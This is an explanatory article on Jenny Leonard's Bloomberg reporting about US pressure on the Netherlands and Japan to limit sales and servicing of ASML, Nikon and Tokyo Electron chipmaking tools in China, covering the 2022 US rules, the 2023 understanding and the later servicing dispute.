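# Jenny Leonard's reporting on US pressure on the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking tools

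## Jenny Leonard, the machines and the US rules of October 2022

Jenny Leonard is a Bloomberg News reporter who covers trade and economic policy. Since January 2023 she and several colleagues have reported on a long American effort to make the Netherlands and Japan limit the machines their companies sell to Chinese chip factories. The main companies are ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and two Japanese firms, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. The stories cover an unannounced understanding between the three governments in January 2023, a dispute over whether foreign engineers may keep repairing machines already in China, and, in June 2026, American suspicions that China had obtained a machine the Dutch government bars ASML from shipping there.

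The reporting mattered because the governments disclosed so little. On 27 January 2023, the day the talks in Washington ended, the Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte said of the subject that "we only communicate in a very limited way" (Bloomberg, *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit*, 2023). For weeks afterwards, chip companies and investors had little information besides press accounts. The stories could also move share prices. Tokyo Electron's shares fell 4.4% when *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden’s chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025) reported new talks about repairs.

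### The reporter and the sources

Leonard came to the subject from trade policy. She has a degree in American studies from Duke University and one in journalism from Northwestern, and before Bloomberg she was an associate editor at Inside U.S. Trade, a specialist publication, where she broke stories about the first Trump administration's trade team (Roush, 2018, *Leonard hired by Bloomberg to cover trade*). She started as a Bloomberg trade reporter in May 2018. She moved to the White House team in January 2021 (Roush, 2021, *Bloomberg’s Leonard moving to White House team*), so she was on that beat when the Biden administration wrote its chip controls. By June 2025 she had moved to Germany to cover economic policy, a beat that still included "trade and national security", as she wrote on LinkedIn (quoted in Roush, 2025, *Bloomberg’s Leonard moves to Germany*). A year later she again shared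 a byline on ASML, with Hawkins, in *US tells ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip tool*.

Leonard did all of this reporting with colleagues. She shares the byline with Cagan Koc on the January 2023 stories, with Mackenzie Hawkins on later ones, and with Takashi Mochizuki on a September 2024 story about Chinese threats of retaliation against Japan, which is listed on Fortune's author page, *Jenny Leonard*. Reprints sometimes omit the names. One copy of the 27 January 2023 story credits only "Bloomberg News", so readers need a headline list on Google News to connect it with Leonard and Koc. Shared bylines also don't show who found out what, so nobody outside the newsroom can credit a particular fact to Leonard alone.

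Most of the important facts come from unnamed sources. The January 2023 story cites "people familiar with the matter" for the agreement itself, the lack of any plan to announce it, and the expectation that putting it into law could take months. The phrase doesn't indicate how many people there were, whom they worked for or which country they were from. The most specific passage, that the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling at least some of its immersion machines to China and that Japan would put similar limits on Nikon, has no attribution. None of the named sources confirms any of this. Rutte said only that talks were continuing, and ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, had spoken two days earlier about the American campaign in general. A White House spokeswoman did not immediately respond and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, which leaves open whether the story was fully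 accurate.

The February 2025 story is more informative about its sources. Hawkins and colleagues said some sources asked for anonymity because the deliberations were private, and they attributed one claim, about an earlier arrangement with the Dutch, to "two senior Biden officials". Readers can therefore at least allow for former officials' interest in how their own negotiation looks.

An outsider can check the on-record quotations and whether competitors found the same thing. The Associated Press had its own source for the January 2023 deal, cited in *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023). But two anonymous accounts may come from the same official, so this kind of agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A document that comes out later, such as a regulation or a licence record, is a better test, though one may not always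 appear in the Dutch case. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the Dutch government could switch from judging licence applications case by case to presuming denial without ever publishing the change. There may therefore never be a public document against which to check some of what Leonard's sources described.

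### The machines and who makes them

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. Deposition machines lay down a thin film, and a coating machine spreads a light-sensitive chemical, the resist, on top. A lithography scanner then shines light through a patterned plate, the photomask, to transfer the pattern to the resist. After the resist is developed, etching machines cut the pattern into the film. Other machines clean and inspect the wafer, and the cycle repeats dozens of times for an advanced chip.

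ASML and Nikon make lithography scanners, while Tokyo Electron makes coating, etching and deposition machines. Press accounts often blur this difference by naming the three companies together in a sentence about "chipmaking machinery" and then discussing lithography. Specialists add to the confusion, since CSIS counts resist-processing machines as lithography equipment. The difference matters politically because Tokyo Electron competes directly with American companies, whereas no American company sells a rival to ASML's scanners.

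Shorter wavelengths of light print finer patterns, which gives the scanners a natural order. CSIS ranks five types, from the most advanced down:

| Type | Light | Commercial use dates from |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | late 2010s |
| Argon fluoride immersion, a deep ultraviolet (DUV) type | 193 nm, through water | mid-2000s |
| Argon fluoride dry (DUV) | 193 nm | late 1990s |
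| Krypton fluoride (DUV) | 248 nm | late 1980s |
| I-line | 365 nm | mid-1980s or earlier |

Only ASML makes EUV machines. They cost $150 million to $400 million each and contain more than 100,000 parts, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. The most advanced are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026).

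Immersion DUV, one step below EUV, caused most of the diplomatic trouble. An immersion scanner uses the same 193-nanometre light as its dry predecessor but holds a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* notes that ASML makes nearly all of these machines too, and that Nikon is the other supplier. Factories routinely use them to make older chips, such as those at 28 nanometres. By exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns, a technique called multi-patterning, a factory can also print finer features than a single exposure allows. Each extra pass adds cost and another chance of error, and CSIS doubted in early 2023 that anyone could make advanced chips competitively with old equipment alone. But because the same machine can make both kinds of chip, a government that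 wants to block only the advanced ones cannot do so based on the type of machine alone.

### The rules of 7 October 2022

The campaign that Leonard reported on began with American rules for American companies. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the means of making them. Its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), drew a line for each main kind of chip. For logic chips, the processors, the line was 16 or 14 nanometres and below, with the three-dimensional transistors that the industry uses at that level. For DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, it was 18 nanometres or less, and for NAND, its long-term storage, 128 layers or more. (Nanometre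 figures for logic chips are generation names more than measurements.)

The controls on machines worked in two ways. The bureau listed eleven types of equipment useful only for chips beyond those lines and required an export licence to send any of them to China, whoever the customer was. For the much larger range of equipment used for both old and new chips, the seller needed a licence if it knew that the machine was going to a factory that made chips beyond the lines. The bureau would presume denial for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for plants in China belonging to companies from the United States and a list of friendly countries. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips. SMIC's 14-nanometre plants could expect refusal for both kinds of equipment, while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy the general-purpose machines but not the eleven listed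 types.

The rules restricted people as well as goods. The rule text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies and anyone in the United States, to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China. Support included shipping items that US export law did not otherwise cover, helping someone else ship them, and servicing them. Licence applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, so the requirement worked as a ban.

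Servicing means maintaining, repairing and supplying parts for machines that a customer has already installed. Chipmaking machines soon drift out of tolerance, and Hawkins and colleagues wrote that without regular maintenance they can quickly become unable to meet the demands of chip production. A ban on servicing therefore wears down machines that a ban on sales would leave running. The October rule on US persons stopped American engineers from servicing machines at advanced Chinese plants, but it did not cover Dutch engineers working on Dutch machines. The later dispute over servicing grew out of that gap.

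Two other instruments recur in Leonard's stories. One is the entity list, which names organisations that the US government has reasonable cause to believe are involved, or risk becoming involved, in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them US-controlled items, often including items that other Chinese customers can buy without one. The October rule tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including supercomputing centres, universities and chip designers. In December 2022 the Commerce Department added Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's most advanced lithography company, whose best machine was a dry argon fluoride prototype.

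The foreign direct product rule, or FDPR, extends American controls to goods made in other countries. It applies to a product that is going to a destination, use or customer the rule specifies and that was made either with certain American technology or software or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology. In October 2022 the bureau created one version for advanced computing chips bound for China and another for supercomputers there, and it widened the version tied to the entity list. It did not write one for foreign chipmaking tools in general, so Washington would have to ask the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict sales by ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron.

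Officials gave military reasons for the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens, and that the bureau intended to limit China's ability to develop AI for such uses. Because China's policy was to merge civilian and military research, the bureau argued, a seller often could not tell which chips would end up in weapons, so it controlled the capability to make the chips. CSIS cautions that such justifications serve partly to show that a rule fits the government's legal powers. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, was blunter in December 2023. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* quotes her as saying that America was a couple of years ahead of China and "No way are we going to let them catch up". Keeping a general lead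 in AI and chips is a wider aim than denying China certain weapons, and it was harder to persuade allies that exported chipmaking machines to support it.

### Why Washington needed The Hague and Tokyo

American companies, chiefly Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, were dominant or sole suppliers of several kinds of deposition, etching and inspection equipment. Nearly every Chinese chip factory depended on them, so the October rules had an immediate effect. But barring the Americans from a large and growing market also gave Dutch and Japanese companies a new reason to develop substitutes. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The second figure looks optimistic, since CSIS wrote in the same paper that new product lines would cost the Dutch and Japanese firms billions of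 dollars in research. Even if the substitutes took much longer, US companies would still lose revenue to foreign competitors, and China would still get its machines.

Lithography was the other reason. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99% of the world market for scanners and steppers, an older type of lithography machine. The United States had no advanced scanners of its own to withhold from China.

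The United States had already tried to persuade the Dutch once, over EUV. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020, describes what followed. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. They could demand a US licence if American components made up more than 25% of a foreign product's value, so the Commerce Department audited the machine, but its American share was too low. Officials then held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo pressed Rutte in June 2019, and on 18 July, during a visit to the White House, Rutte received an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology.

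The licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for the pressure but could confirm the lapse in a public database of Dutch licences. Readers of later stories often had no such record to check. It is a reasonable inference that the pressure caused the decision. AEI describes the result as a Dutch export ban since 2019, though more exactly the government stopped granting licences. The House Select Committee on the CCP's report *Selling the Forges of the Future* later found that country-wide controls had kept only the most advanced equipment, such as EUV machines, from China, while toolmakers went on supplying large quantities of other highly capable machines.

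In 2021, well before the October rules, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, proposed restricting more than EUV machines. Its *Technology Protection* recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan align their licensing and presume denial for both EUV and argon fluoride immersion machines. The commission expected this to slow Chinese production of 7- and 5-nanometre chips and to constrain everything at 16 nanometres or below, the range it considered most useful for advanced AI. It expected this partly because Chinese firms would find it harder to repair or replace their existing equipment. In October 2022 Washington adopted the 16-nanometre threshold for US companies. The Dutch were already refusing to license EUV exports to China, so immersion DUV was the main lithography question in the talks that Leonard and Koc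 reported on in January 2023.

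## The January 2023 understanding and the rules that followed

### From a Dutch plan to talks in Washington

In November 2022 Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch minister for foreign trade, acknowledged that the Netherlands was discussing new limits on chipmaking tools with Washington, but said that it would not copy the American measures "one-to-one". On 8 December Bloomberg reported that the Dutch were planning new controls and that a deal could come as early as January. The Dutch foreign ministry, the White House and ASML declined to comment, according to Reuters' *Netherlands plans new curbs on chip-making equipment sales to China* (2022). Bloomberg also reported that the Dutch might bar sales of equipment able to make chips at 14 nanometres or below. That would cover ASML's best DUV machines and match the rules for American toolmakers, as van Gerven (2022) noted in the Dutch trade publication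 Bits & Chips.

Four days later Bloomberg reported that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed in principle to tighten their controls and would probably announce at least some of the American measures within weeks. Its sources were not authorised to speak publicly. In the copy that ran in the Taipei Times (2022), they again described a ban on machines for 14-nanometre chips or better. One of them said Tokyo had had to overcome opposition from Japanese companies that wanted to keep their Chinese customers. China had bought about 40% of Japan's $24 billion in chip-equipment exports the year before, according to *Japan and the Netherlands just picked sides in the U.S.-China cold war* (Carpenter, 2022). Neither the Taipei Times copy nor the Reuters summary of the 8 December story names a reporter, so they don't show whether Leonard worked on either story.

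Officials said little on the record. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he would not "get ahead of any announcements". Yasutoshi Nishimura, Japan's trade minister, said only that Tokyo was in discussions and was asking Japanese firms about the effect of the American rules. Reuters' *U.S. consults with Japan, Netherlands on chip restrictions as China pushes back* (2022) reported that Washington had confirmed it was talking to both countries. When Dutch legislators asked about the supposed agreement, the government gave written answers, published in the papers of the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2022), that referred them to a letter of 1 December and to a confidential technical briefing on 8 December, the day of Bloomberg's first story. Some legislators may therefore have known more than newspaper readers.

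In January Rutte and the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, each discussed their plans with Biden at the White House. Rutte then told Bloomberg in Davos that he was "fairly confident that we will get there". Bloomberg added that the two allies would probably not go as far as the American rules (South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* carried the story).

Leonard's confirmed bylines start on 27 January, when she and Koc published two stories. Google News lists Koc first on the earlier story and Leonard first on the later one. In the earlier story, they reported that the talks could end that day. Reuters' *Japan, Netherlands to join U.S. in restricting chip equipment exports to China* (2023) relayed this, along with a Japanese government spokesman's promise of "appropriate steps". In the later story, they reported that the talks had ended in agreement. The China Project's *Japan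 and the Netherlands join U.S. chip curbs to China* credited Bloomberg with reporting the deal first.

Four claims in that second story for Bloomberg could be checked against later documents: that at least some of ASML's immersion machines would be barred, that Nikon would face similar limits, that no announcement was planned, and that the legal work would take months. Asked about the talks that day, Rutte said that if something came of them, "it is questionable if this will be made very visible". Wennink doubted that the American campaign would work in the long run, because he expected China to develop the machines it could no longer import: "That will take time, but ultimately they will get there."

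### An understanding without a published text

Other reporters soon published the same outline. *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*, in the New York Times (Swanson, 2023), cites one person familiar with the terms, who said they included at least some restrictions on DUV machines. ASML then partly confirmed the deal, saying it understood that the governments had reached an agreement and that implementation would "take time", according to Silicon UK's *Japan, Netherlands ‘Join US China Chip Sanctions’*. ASML's statement was also second-hand, since the company was relying partly on comments from government officials.

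In the weeks that followed, journalists and chip companies "struggled in vain" to learn the details, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. CSIS thought the governments were keeping quiet to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. Some officials told the think tank that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because the parties had yet to settle some details. A formal deal would have terms that could later be compared with the rules, whereas an understanding let each government choose which machines to restrict and when, and say in public that it was acting alone.

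CSIS's own sources confirmed that the understanding included a limit on advanced lithography and a promise that Dutch and Japanese companies would not "backfill" by selling the kinds of machine that American companies no longer could. CSIS inferred most of the rest from the law.

The Netherlands already required licences to export goods on a list kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The list covered a lithography scanner only if its light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if it could print features of 45 nanometres or less according to a set formula. Immersion scanners use light of exactly 193 nanometres, and the formula ignored multi-patterning, so in practice the list covered only EUV machines. Changing the list required consensus, and Russia, a member, had made clear that it would veto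 any reform. So if the Dutch had agreed to restrict more than EUV exports, which they already refused to license, they needed another legal basis. CSIS suggested Article 4 of the EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which lets a member state require licences for unlisted items that may help to make weapons of mass destruction. That route would also spare the government a vote in parliament, where its majority was thin. CSIS expected the controls to extend as far as immersion DUV machines.

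### What The Hague and Tokyo published

On 8 March 2023, forty days after the Washington talks, Schreinemacher wrote to parliament that the government was preparing national controls on advanced chipmaking tools. The official text, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), gave as reasons the strategic importance of chips for future military and civilian uses, technological developments and the "geopolitical context". ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), issued the same day, specified that the company would need licences for its most advanced immersion DUV systems. ASML took this to mean the Twinscan NXT:2000i and later models, according to the Internet Governance Project's *New Dutch semiconductor export controls, a global regime grows* (2023).

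Leonard and Koc's cautious "at least some" was right, because the first Dutch rule did not cover some older DUV machines, as the Dutch trade publication Computable noted. The government had left them out deliberately. It told the Tweede Kamer that it was choosing measures as precisely, or "surgically", as possible to avoid disrupting the supply of ordinary technology, and that it would consider more if exports of more common equipment turned out to harm security. The 14-nanometre threshold from the December stories fits the Dutch rule less well. Factories can also make 14-nanometre chips on older immersion machines by using multi-patterning, so a ban on every machine capable of making them would have gone further than the Dutch rule did.

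The binding text is the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, on 30 June. It is a ministerial order, so CSIS was right that the government could act without a new law, but it had picked the wrong article, as the order cites a Dutch decree on strategic goods. Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to introduce supplemental export controls for advanced semiconductor production equipment* (2023) explained that exporters would need a licence from 1 September to send the listed equipment outside the EU. The order did not ban servicing machines already in China. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), Schreinemacher said the government had acted "on national security grounds".

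On paper, the Dutch order was weaker than Leonard and Koc had described. They wrote that the Netherlands would "prevent" ASML from selling the machines, but the order only required ASML to ask for permission. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer on 21 April, Schreinemacher called the measures "country-neutral". Whether they amounted to a ban for Chinese buyers depended on how the government would decide applications, and in March ASML could only state its "expectation" of that policy. In one respect, though, the Dutch controls were wider than the January story suggested, because they covered advanced deposition machines as well as lithography.

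Japan's rules were much wider. On 31 March the trade ministry proposed requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking tool, used for cleaning, deposition, annealing (a heat treatment), lithography, etching and testing. About ten Japanese companies would need licences. Bloomberg called the range broader than expected in a story that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023). Leonard and Koc had named Tokyo Electron among the companies that the agreement would affect, but they gave specific limits only for Nikon. Even for lithography, "similar" was an understatement, because the Japanese list covered all immersion machines and the Dutch list only the newest. Japan's rules did include the threshold from December, requiring a licence for etching machines good enough for 14- and 16-nanometre chips.

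The ministry issued the final Japanese text on 23 May. CSIS's English translation, *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, shows that the text defines each machine by the technology it uses or the performance it reaches. Exports to China would need individual permission. Exports to 42 other countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, would need only a simplified procedure, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023).

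Nishimura denied that the rules were a ban, which was fair, since they required licenses. He also said that Japan had not coordinated the move with the United States. That is hard to accept at face value, because American officials had lobbied for months and Japan's list was close in scope to the American one. He may have meant that Tokyo had drawn up the list itself, which an "understanding" would have allowed. Without a text from January, outsiders cannot tell whether Japan had already promised to control all 23 types or added some later, or what, if anything, Washington offered in return.

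Leonard and Koc's sources were right that the governments would not present the agreement to the public in January. The restrictions themselves could hardly stay secret, since exporters cannot comply with a licensing rule they have never seen. The forecast that implementation could take months also held:

| Rule | First official notice | Legal text | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, first order | 8 March 2023 | 30 June 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
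| Japan, 23 types of tool | 31 March 2023 | 23 May 2023 | 23 July 2023 |

Both governments kept adding to their rules. A Dutch order of 2 September 2024 extended the licence requirement and replaced the technical annex that lists the equipment (Staatscourant, 2024). A further order replaced the annex again from 1 April 2025 and added the Dutch law on strategic services to the legal basis, but licences that exporters already held stayed under the old terms (Staatscourant, 2025). In early 2025, Japan prepared an extension covering advanced chips, lithography equipment and the coolers that quantum computers need, according to *Japan plans to curb exports of chips and quantum-computing tech* (Negishi, 2025).

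### Sales to China before and after the deadlines

Chinese chipmakers knew from January 2023 that restrictions were coming, and had about six months to buy Japanese tools before Japan's took effect. They had longer to buy ASML's machines, because the company held Dutch licences to keep shipping some of its best immersion scanners to China until January 2024, four months after the Dutch order came into force. American officials later resented these early shipments, and had tried to stop some of them at the time.

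*U.S. pressured Netherlands to block China-bound chip machinery*, a Bloomberg story by Koc and Jacobs without Leonard's byline, made that attempt public. According to their unnamed sources, Sullivan called the Dutch government in late 2023, and Dutch officials told the Americans to raise the matter directly with ASML. US officials then asked the company to halt scheduled deliveries immediately, and it cancelled a limited number. Huawei had released a smartphone that year with an advanced chip that, Bloomberg had reported, was made with ASML immersion machines.

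After the story appeared, ASML confirmed that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of its licences, affecting a small number of Chinese customers. It also said it had talked with the US government about the reach of American export rules, but did not say that it had cancelled anything at Washington's request. The public statements don't show whether the company's cancellation or the government's revocation came first, or whether one caused the other. They do show that the Dutch government had been willing to license the machines for China until around the last weeks of 2023, although the January 2023 account had described it as preventing sales.

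In the last quarter of 2022, right after the American rules, exports of chipmaking tools to China were down from a year earlier by 16% for Japan, 44% for the Netherlands and 50% for the United States, according to The Aerospace Corporation's *Chip equipment exports to China tumble as U.S. pushes decoupling*. In March 2023 ASML still expected its sales in China to stay flat that year at about $2.3 billion while its total sales grew by a quarter, VOA reported.

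Over the following two years, ASML's equipment sales grew faster in China than elsewhere, and Tokyo Electron also did better in China than in the rest of its market, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained figures from five toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Together they earned $38 billion in revenue from China in their 2024 financial years, 39% of their worldwide total. That was 66% more than in 2022, which implies a starting point of roughly $23 billion. ASML sold more than half of its immersion machines to China in 2024. The revenue figures include services as well as machines, and the committee assumed the companies' numbers were accurate.

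CSIS considers it most likely that Chinese factories were stockpiling machines because they expected further controls. ASML's chief executive told investors in July 2024 that Chinese purchases would probably fall because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, and a Lam Research executive described similar behaviour the next month. Some machines had apparently not yet been installed.

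The slow Dutch and Japanese timetable doesn't explain the whole increase. The three American companies had been under the October 2022 rules from the beginning, and their Chinese revenue also grew faster than their revenue elsewhere. Much of the equipment was legal to sell throughout, because all three governments had aimed their rules at the advanced end of the market. But the committee did find a difference between the companies in their sales to Chinese customers under US restrictions. The non-American toolmakers had substantially increased their revenue from these customers while Washington tightened the rules for American ones. Those sales declined slightly in partial figures up to March and April 2025. The promise about backfilling that CSIS had heard of in early 2023 evidently did not stop Dutch and Japanese companies from selling more to these customers, though it is unclear from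 the totals whether any sale replaced an American machine.

Wennink's prediction has come true only in part. Chinese toolmakers supplied between 9.6% and 15% of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2023, depending on the estimate, and almost all of what they supplied was for older chips. The House committee, whose data ran into early 2025, found that China had not yet produced a commercially viable DUV machine. China's effort to build its own machines began before the export controls. An official Chinese roadmap from 2015 set targets for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030.

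## The dispute over repairing machines already in China

### How servicing works as a lever

By 2024, a ban on new sales could not stop Chinese factories from using the machines they had already bought. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that China has several hundred immersion scanners, and that Chinese customers bought about 90 of them from ASML in 2024 alone. The scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does at the customer's factory. As long as that maintenance continues, they could run indefinitely.

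Maintenance is especially important for factories that make advanced chips on older scanners. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and without EUV the factory has to expose the dozen or so most critical layers two, three or four times, aligning each exposure with the last. The institute therefore estimates that Chinese plants use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, does with EUV machines. A scanner that is out of action for a week, or slightly out of alignment, is probably a bigger problem for such a plant than for one making simpler chips in single passes.

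American toolmakers had already ended all maintenance at advanced Chinese factories, including remote support, after Washington's October 2022 rule on US persons, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had earlier worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department. Dutch and Japanese rules did not restrict most servicing, and as of November 2025 engineers from allied companies were still working on site at advanced plants, including those of SMIC and Huawei. One plant that benefited was SMIC South, which has China's largest 7-nanometre production line. McGuire thought that without ASML's help China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines at all.

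### The requests to The Hague and Tokyo

Lim (2024), in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*, recounted other outlets' reports that in spring 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Dutch government to order companies to stop servicing sensitive machines they had sold to China before the sales controls took full effect. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, was due in the Netherlands the following week. Washington had reportedly asked Japan in early March to widen its own curbs. Beijing was also pressing the Dutch, and when Rutte visited in late March, Xi Jinping warned him that cutting off supply chains would lead only to "division and confrontation".

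The Netherlands appeared to have given in to US pressure at the end of August, when Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Dutch government would limit ASML's repair work in China. ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines there and supply spare parts for them expired at the end of the year, and the government reportedly would not renew them. Van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, relayed the story and added that Washington had reportedly threatened to stop the servicing on its own if the Dutch and Japanese would not.

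The Dutch could have let the licences lapse without publishing anything, and their leaders' public statements were less definite than the report. Dick Schoof, Rutte's successor as prime minister, said at about the same time that he would weigh ASML's interests against the American demands on servicing, which suggests that the decision had not yet been made (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML CEO calls out US export curbs as “economically motivated”*).

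### China's threats to Japan

On 2 September 2024, Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024) reported in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* that Tokyo feared Chinese retaliation if it further restricted either sales or servicing of chipmaking tools. Senior Chinese officials had repeatedly told their Japanese counterparts that the retaliation would be severe. Toyota had privately told Japanese officials that China might cut off critical minerals that carmakers need, so a rule about repairing chipmaking tools could have hurt the much bigger car industry. Toyota's worry carried weight because it is one of Japan's most important companies and had invested in TSMC's new chip complex in Kumamoto.

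Leonard and her co-authors cited a precedent for Toyota's concern. In 2010, after a clash in disputed waters of the East China Sea, China temporarily stopped exporting rare earths to Japan, which shook the Japanese electronics industry and threatened the supply of high-power magnets. Japan had since tried to reduce its reliance on Chinese rare earths, with mixed success. China had also restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite in 2023. Some of the sources said American officials took the danger seriously enough to work with Tokyo on a plan for securing minerals.

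Nobody confirmed the threats on the record. The story attributes them, and Toyota's warning, to "people familiar with the matter" whose nationality it does not give. Japan's trade ministry had no immediate comment, a Toyota spokesperson spoke generally about procurement, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it opposed attempts to draw other countries into a technology blockade. Japanese officials who wanted to resist Washington would have had a reason to publicise the threats. American officials had less reason to, although some of the story's sources were clearly close to them, since they described the administration as confident of an agreement with Japan by the end of the year. That forecast was wrong, as American officials were still asking Japan for limits on servicing in February 2025. The threats were conditional, and because Japan did not ban servicing, China never had to show whether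 it would carry them out.

The story also separates two sets of talks that other accounts tend to conflate. The first concerned the US rules of October 2022, which Washington wanted its allies to match fully, above all by stopping ASML and Tokyo Electron from repairing restricted machines in China. The second concerned measures the United States had not yet adopted, covering high-bandwidth memory (a fast memory that AI chips need), more kinds of chipmaking tool and certain Chinese companies. American officials wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to match these as well, but the drafts exempted allies. An ally could therefore be exempt from the new American rules and still face pressure over repairs under the old ones.

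### The FDPR as a threat

In both sets of talks, Washington had the option of turning to the foreign direct product rule. The rule would let it control Dutch and Japanese products directly, without requiring the minimum share of American value that had kept it from blocking ASML's EUV sale on its own. ASML's scanners depend on light sources from Cymer, a company in California, and the American Enterprise Institute suggested in 2026 that the president could use the rule to restrict American parts and software in servicing, as a last resort if diplomacy failed.

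A senior administration official told Leonard and colleagues that the United States preferred a diplomatic solution but would not rule out the FDPR. They wrote that the Americans had so far not used it in those talks against Japan and other key allies, who considered it draconian. Such a threat is useful only while the other side believes it, but carrying it out would have damaged the cooperation that Washington also needed on minerals and the new rules.

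The administration was also under pressure at home. On 13 August Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, Democrats from California, had written to Commerce Department officials about "unilateral export controls with questionable national security benefits". They urged the department to use all its leverage on allies, and said they would support tariffs, if necessary, on allied tools that competed with American ones. American companies had proposed a narrower threat of extra licensing requirements for allied firms that kept servicing customers whom American firms had to refuse.

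The Commerce Department issued its new rules on 2 December 2024. They controlled more kinds of tool and restricted licences for software that can adapt DUV machines to multi-patterning, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Leonard and colleagues had been right about the exemption for allies in the drafts. It survived, and McGuire testified a year later that key allies were still exempt from American extraterritorial controls on chipmaking tools. The administration had gone ahead without getting its allies to stop repairs. McGuire wanted Washington to use the exemptions as leverage by suspending them until the Netherlands and Japan matched its rules.

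### The handshake that failed

On 24 February 2025, Hawkins, Koc, Leonard and colleagues reported that the Biden administration had reached a "handshake agreement" with The Hague on limiting maintenance in China. Citing two senior Biden officials, they wrote that the Dutch "demurred" after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election.

This is compatible with Bloomberg's report of the previous August. The maintenance licences were due to expire at the end of December, so the Dutch could have meant to let them lapse and changed their minds after the election. But the two reports describe very different degrees of commitment. In the August report the Dutch were going ahead with limits, and Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki repeated a few days later that The Hague was "planning to impose some servicing restrictions". The February report described an informal promise that the Dutch had not kept.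 The Dutch may have decided on limits and then seen no reason to accept the consequences for the sake of an outgoing administration. Or the promise may always have been softer than the sources made it sound, which would fit Schoof's remark. The former officials had an interest in the first explanation, because it makes the election responsible for the failure of their negotiation. The Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, so the only account of the promise comes from the former officials.

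Unlike the January 2023 understanding, the handshake led to no known limit. In June 2025, van Gerven (2025) wrote in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* that the Netherlands reportedly still allowed service and repair in China. The Dutch had added the strategic-services law to the legal basis of their chip-tool order that April, which might look like preparation for a limit.

The Trump administration wanted much the same thing as the Biden administration. Hawkins and colleagues reported that Trump officials had met their Dutch and Japanese counterparts about restricting the work of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's engineers. One of the former Biden officials said that Trump's national security staff had been receptive to the priorities Biden's team handed over. The reporters wrote that new American regulations could take months and that it was unclear whether the allies would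 be more receptive.

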